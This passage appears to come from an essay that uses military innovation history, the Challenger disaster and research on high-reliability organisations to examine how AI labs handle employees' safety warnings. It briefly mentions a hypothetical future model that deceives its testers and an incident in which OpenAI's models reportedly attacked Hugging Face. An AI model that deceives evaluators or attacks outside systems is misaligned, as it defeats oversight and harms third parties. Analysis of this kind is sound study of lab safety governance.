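The Experimental Mechanised Force did well in some exercises, but Kuo emphasises that it failed in the large exercises that ended each season. In 1927 an infantry division marched overnight and reached the high ground first. The 1928 exercise ended in stalemate. R.J. Collins, who took command after Fuller turned the post down, warned that such forces were vulnerable to anti-tank guns and artillery.

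The enthusiasts explained these problems away. Liddell Hart complained that umpires overrated anti-tank guns, which were expensive to buy but could be represented cheaply with flags. When the military writer Victor Germains criticised the all-tank idea, the Army Quarterly called his objections "theoretical rather than practical". In 1934 a larger mechanised force lost another exercise, and the Royal Tank Corps blamed the force's commander instead of the idea. These reformers used the same evasions that Hill and Gerras found conservatives using against reformers.

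The British army's last design for an armoured division before the war included only one battalion of infantry. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, British forces began almost every battle with more tanks, guns and infantry than their opponents, yet their tanks repeatedly charged German anti-tank guns without enough artillery support. British forces did better once commanders went back to the methods of 1918, in which infantry and artillery led the attack and tanks supported them, and they won the Second Battle of El Alamein this way in autumn 1942. The German army had trained its tanks to work with infantry and artillery from the start.

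Kuo makes a strong case that the British relied too much on tanks alone. Kuo's general theory has less support, because only the British case tests it directly. Other historians have blamed the same defeats on an army that was too conservative, and the Germans also had better anti-tank guns. On either account, Fuller correctly predicted that tanks would be important but was wrong about how to use them.

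AI labs have had plenty of money, so the wicked mismatch does not fit them well as a whole. It may fit their safety work better, because each new model adds to that work and the computing power for it may not keep up. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which never got the computing power it was promised, planned to build an AI system that would do much of the safety research. The plan may have been sensible, but it relied heavily on an unproven capability.

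### Prophets can be wrong

General Giulio Douhet was among the most influential mavericks of the period. During the First World War, an Italian court-martial imprisoned him for criticising the high command's conduct of the war. The authorities cleared him after the disastrous defeat at Caporetto confirmed much of what he had said. In *The Command of the Air* (1921), he argued that bombers could win a war quickly by attacking cities and breaking their inhabitants' will. Billy Mitchell and Hugh Trenchard held similar views, though Trenchard was not an outsider.

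In the Second World War, Allied bombers wrecked German cities and badly damaged the country's fuel supply and transport, but Germany fought on until armies had overrun most of it. An air force that had rejected Douhet's main prediction, that bombing alone could win a war, would not have been ignoring good advice. His career also suggests that being right once, and being punished for it, is poor evidence that someone is right about something else.

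Tuck (2023), a scholar of strategy at King's College London, notes that Barry Posen warned against assuming that change is good in itself. Tuck also cites the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's research on failure, which associated better results with making fewer changes and asking more questions about why things were happening. That finding supports the officers who doubted the all-tank army, and it could also support a lab that declines to rewrite its tests every time an employee objects.

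### The price of a false alarm

It can be worth acting on a warning that is probably wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-week delay costs a lab $20 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm if the warning is correct. The delay is then worthwhile whenever the warning has more than a 1% chance of being right.

Suppose each warning has a 2% chance of being right. The lab should delay every time, and about 49 of every 50 delays will turn out to be unnecessary. Fifty delays would add up to nearly two years. Long before then, managers would probably have stopped believing the warnings, and staff might be embarrassed to give them.

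The lab can avoid much of this loss by checking a warning before it decides whether to delay a release. Admiral Lockwood had to test only three torpedoes with a net to find that they were running too deep. A lab might be able to repeat a sample of its biology test overnight with the search tool switched on. If the scores barely change, it can release the model on time and tell the engineer why. She may still feel ignored, but the lab would have treated her warning properly.

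Some warnings are hard to test. If a researcher warns that a much more capable model would deceive its testers, neither she nor the lab can easily use today's model to show whether she is right. Her managers have to decide based on arguments and weak evidence, as the officers who read Douhet did.

### The warnings nobody hears about

Outsiders do not see a fair sample of warnings. When managers act on one quietly, nobody has much reason to tell a journalist. When they ignore one, the person who gave it may resign or leak it, especially if events prove her right. Here is an invented year at one lab:

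| What happened to the warning | Inside the lab | Known outside |
|---|---:|---:|
| Managers acted on it | 140 | 7 |
| Managers ignored it, and it was mistaken | 45 | 5 |
| Managers ignored it, and it was right | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 22 |

The managers ignored 60 of the 200 warnings, or 30%. But outsiders know of only 22 warnings, and the managers ignored 15 of them, or 68%. The most important failures, in which managers ignored a correct warning, make up 7.5% of all the warnings but 45% of the ones outsiders know about. A journalist could report every known case accurately and still give readers the wrong idea of how the lab usually behaves.

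The bias can also favour the lab. If it published 60 of the warnings it had acted on, instead of only seven becoming known, outsiders would know of those 60 and the 15 it had ignored, and would conclude that managers ignored only 20% of warnings. None of these figures includes warnings that employees were too frightened or discouraged to give.

Most of the public evidence about labs comes from resignations, leaks, lawsuits and accidents, or from the companies' own announcements. These sources can show that a lab ignored a particular warning, but not how often it does so. To estimate that, a researcher would need a complete register of warnings, including routine ones, or a random sample from it.

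Military history has the same problem. Historians write about Sims, who sent Washington 13 reports on his gunnery method, because the method worked. They write much less about officers who were just as persistent about inventions that turned out to be useless.

### What military scholars left out

Scholars of military innovation made this bias worse by studying mostly changes that worked, which makes the people who resisted them look foolish. Adam Grissom noticed in 2006 that these scholars had tacitly defined an innovation as a change that made a force much more effective, so they rarely studied changes that did harm. Kuo notes that Stephen Rosen searched for clearly mistaken innovations in the American armed forces, found none and concluded that the forces' mistakes had been failures to innovate.

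The older theories favour change from the top, so a comparison based on them may also give too much credit to boards and chief executives. It is harder to study an engineer persuading a nearby team to change its test than a director firing someone.

Griffin warns that military innovation researchers take ideas from other disciplines by "borrowing rather than sharing", and then misapply them. One example is the distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning, which comes from management research. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error within its existing rules, as when a lab adds a missing tool to a test. In double-loop learning, it questions the rules, as when a lab asks whether passing such a test is a good reason to release a model. Military writers sometimes treat double-loop learning as good and single-loop learning as bad, but according to the original theory,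 organisations need both.

Using military research to explain AI labs can mislead, because a board differs from a cabinet and a safety team differs from a branch of the navy. Each comparison has to rest on something that works the same way in both places, such as who controls the money or who decides on promotions. Griffin says that most of the research comes from serving or former officers, defence think tanks and academics close to the armed forces, who tend to favour practical questions over theoretical ones. People who study labs could develop the same habit, because they also depend on their subjects for access.

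### Challenger and the danger people got used to

Research on industrial and space accidents offers another explanation of why organisations carry on after a warning. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop rubber O-rings from sealing the rockets' joints. They advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

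The engineers had weakened their case by leaving out the flights without O-ring damage. Some of the flights with damage had taken place in warm weather, so temperature did not seem very important. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. O-rings had suffered damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

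The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers who approved the launch did not knowingly break safety rules to stay on schedule. Engineers had first found a damaged O-ring in 1981. They and their managers studied the problem each time it recurred and decided that the risk was acceptable, and each safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process, in which people come to accept a fault as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet.

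Vaughan's account explains gradual drift better than the military theories do. Posen and Rosen describe contests between people who want different things, whereas Vaughan shows how drift can happen without bad intent or open disagreement. Her account fits parts of the six weeks before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, when staff saw warning signs and let testing continue. But six weeks is a short time for people to get used to a danger, and some of the trouble arose because the people in charge lacked information, a problem Vaughan also found at NASA.

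Her theory is less helpful when executives understand a danger, say so in public and carry on because of a rival. Kier's and Posen's theories suit that case better. Her theory is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. Every large organisation tolerates many small faults, most of them harmless, and investigators can always find the one that mattered once they know the outcome.

### What careful organisations do

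In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began studying organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. On an American carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing. According to Kroll and colleagues, such organisations also take small irregularities seriously, make clear who is accountable for a decision, and investigate failures to improve the system instead of looking first for someone to blame.

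This research explains better than Vaughan's theory or the military theories how a warning can take effect through routine procedure, without a maverick or a minister to push for it. The sailor who raises the alarm does not have to persuade an admiral, because the navy has already decided what will happen when she does. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts works similarly.

Being allowed to object is much weaker than having power over the decision. Kroll and colleagues call Challenger a "limit case" because the engineers could and did object but had no such power. Appointing an official critic may not help either. In experiments that Kroll and colleagues cite, a devil's advocate had little effect when teammates knew the objections were part of the job.

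Carrier crews have the advantage of repeating the same operation thousands of times and knowing what a crash looks like, while labs keep building systems that nobody has operated before. The researchers also chose organisations with good records, so they may have missed others that had the same habits and still had disasters.

Kroll and colleagues would object to part of this comparison. They think AI safety is an ordinary problem of managing complex systems, and they reject the idea that AI is a disaster in itself, which they say distracts from harm in real settings. Many dissenters at the labs believe the opposite. But a lab can get used to a faulty test whether the danger is a wrong medical recommendation or human extinction.

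The best explanation therefore depends on why the lab carried on. If the engineer's colleagues have left the search tool out of five earlier tests and nothing bad has happened, Vaughan's work probably best explains why they don't see a problem. If the chief executive agrees that the test is poor but wants to launch before a rival, the military theories explain more. The research on careful organisations is most useful before either happens, when the lab can still decide who may stop a release and what evidence they will need.
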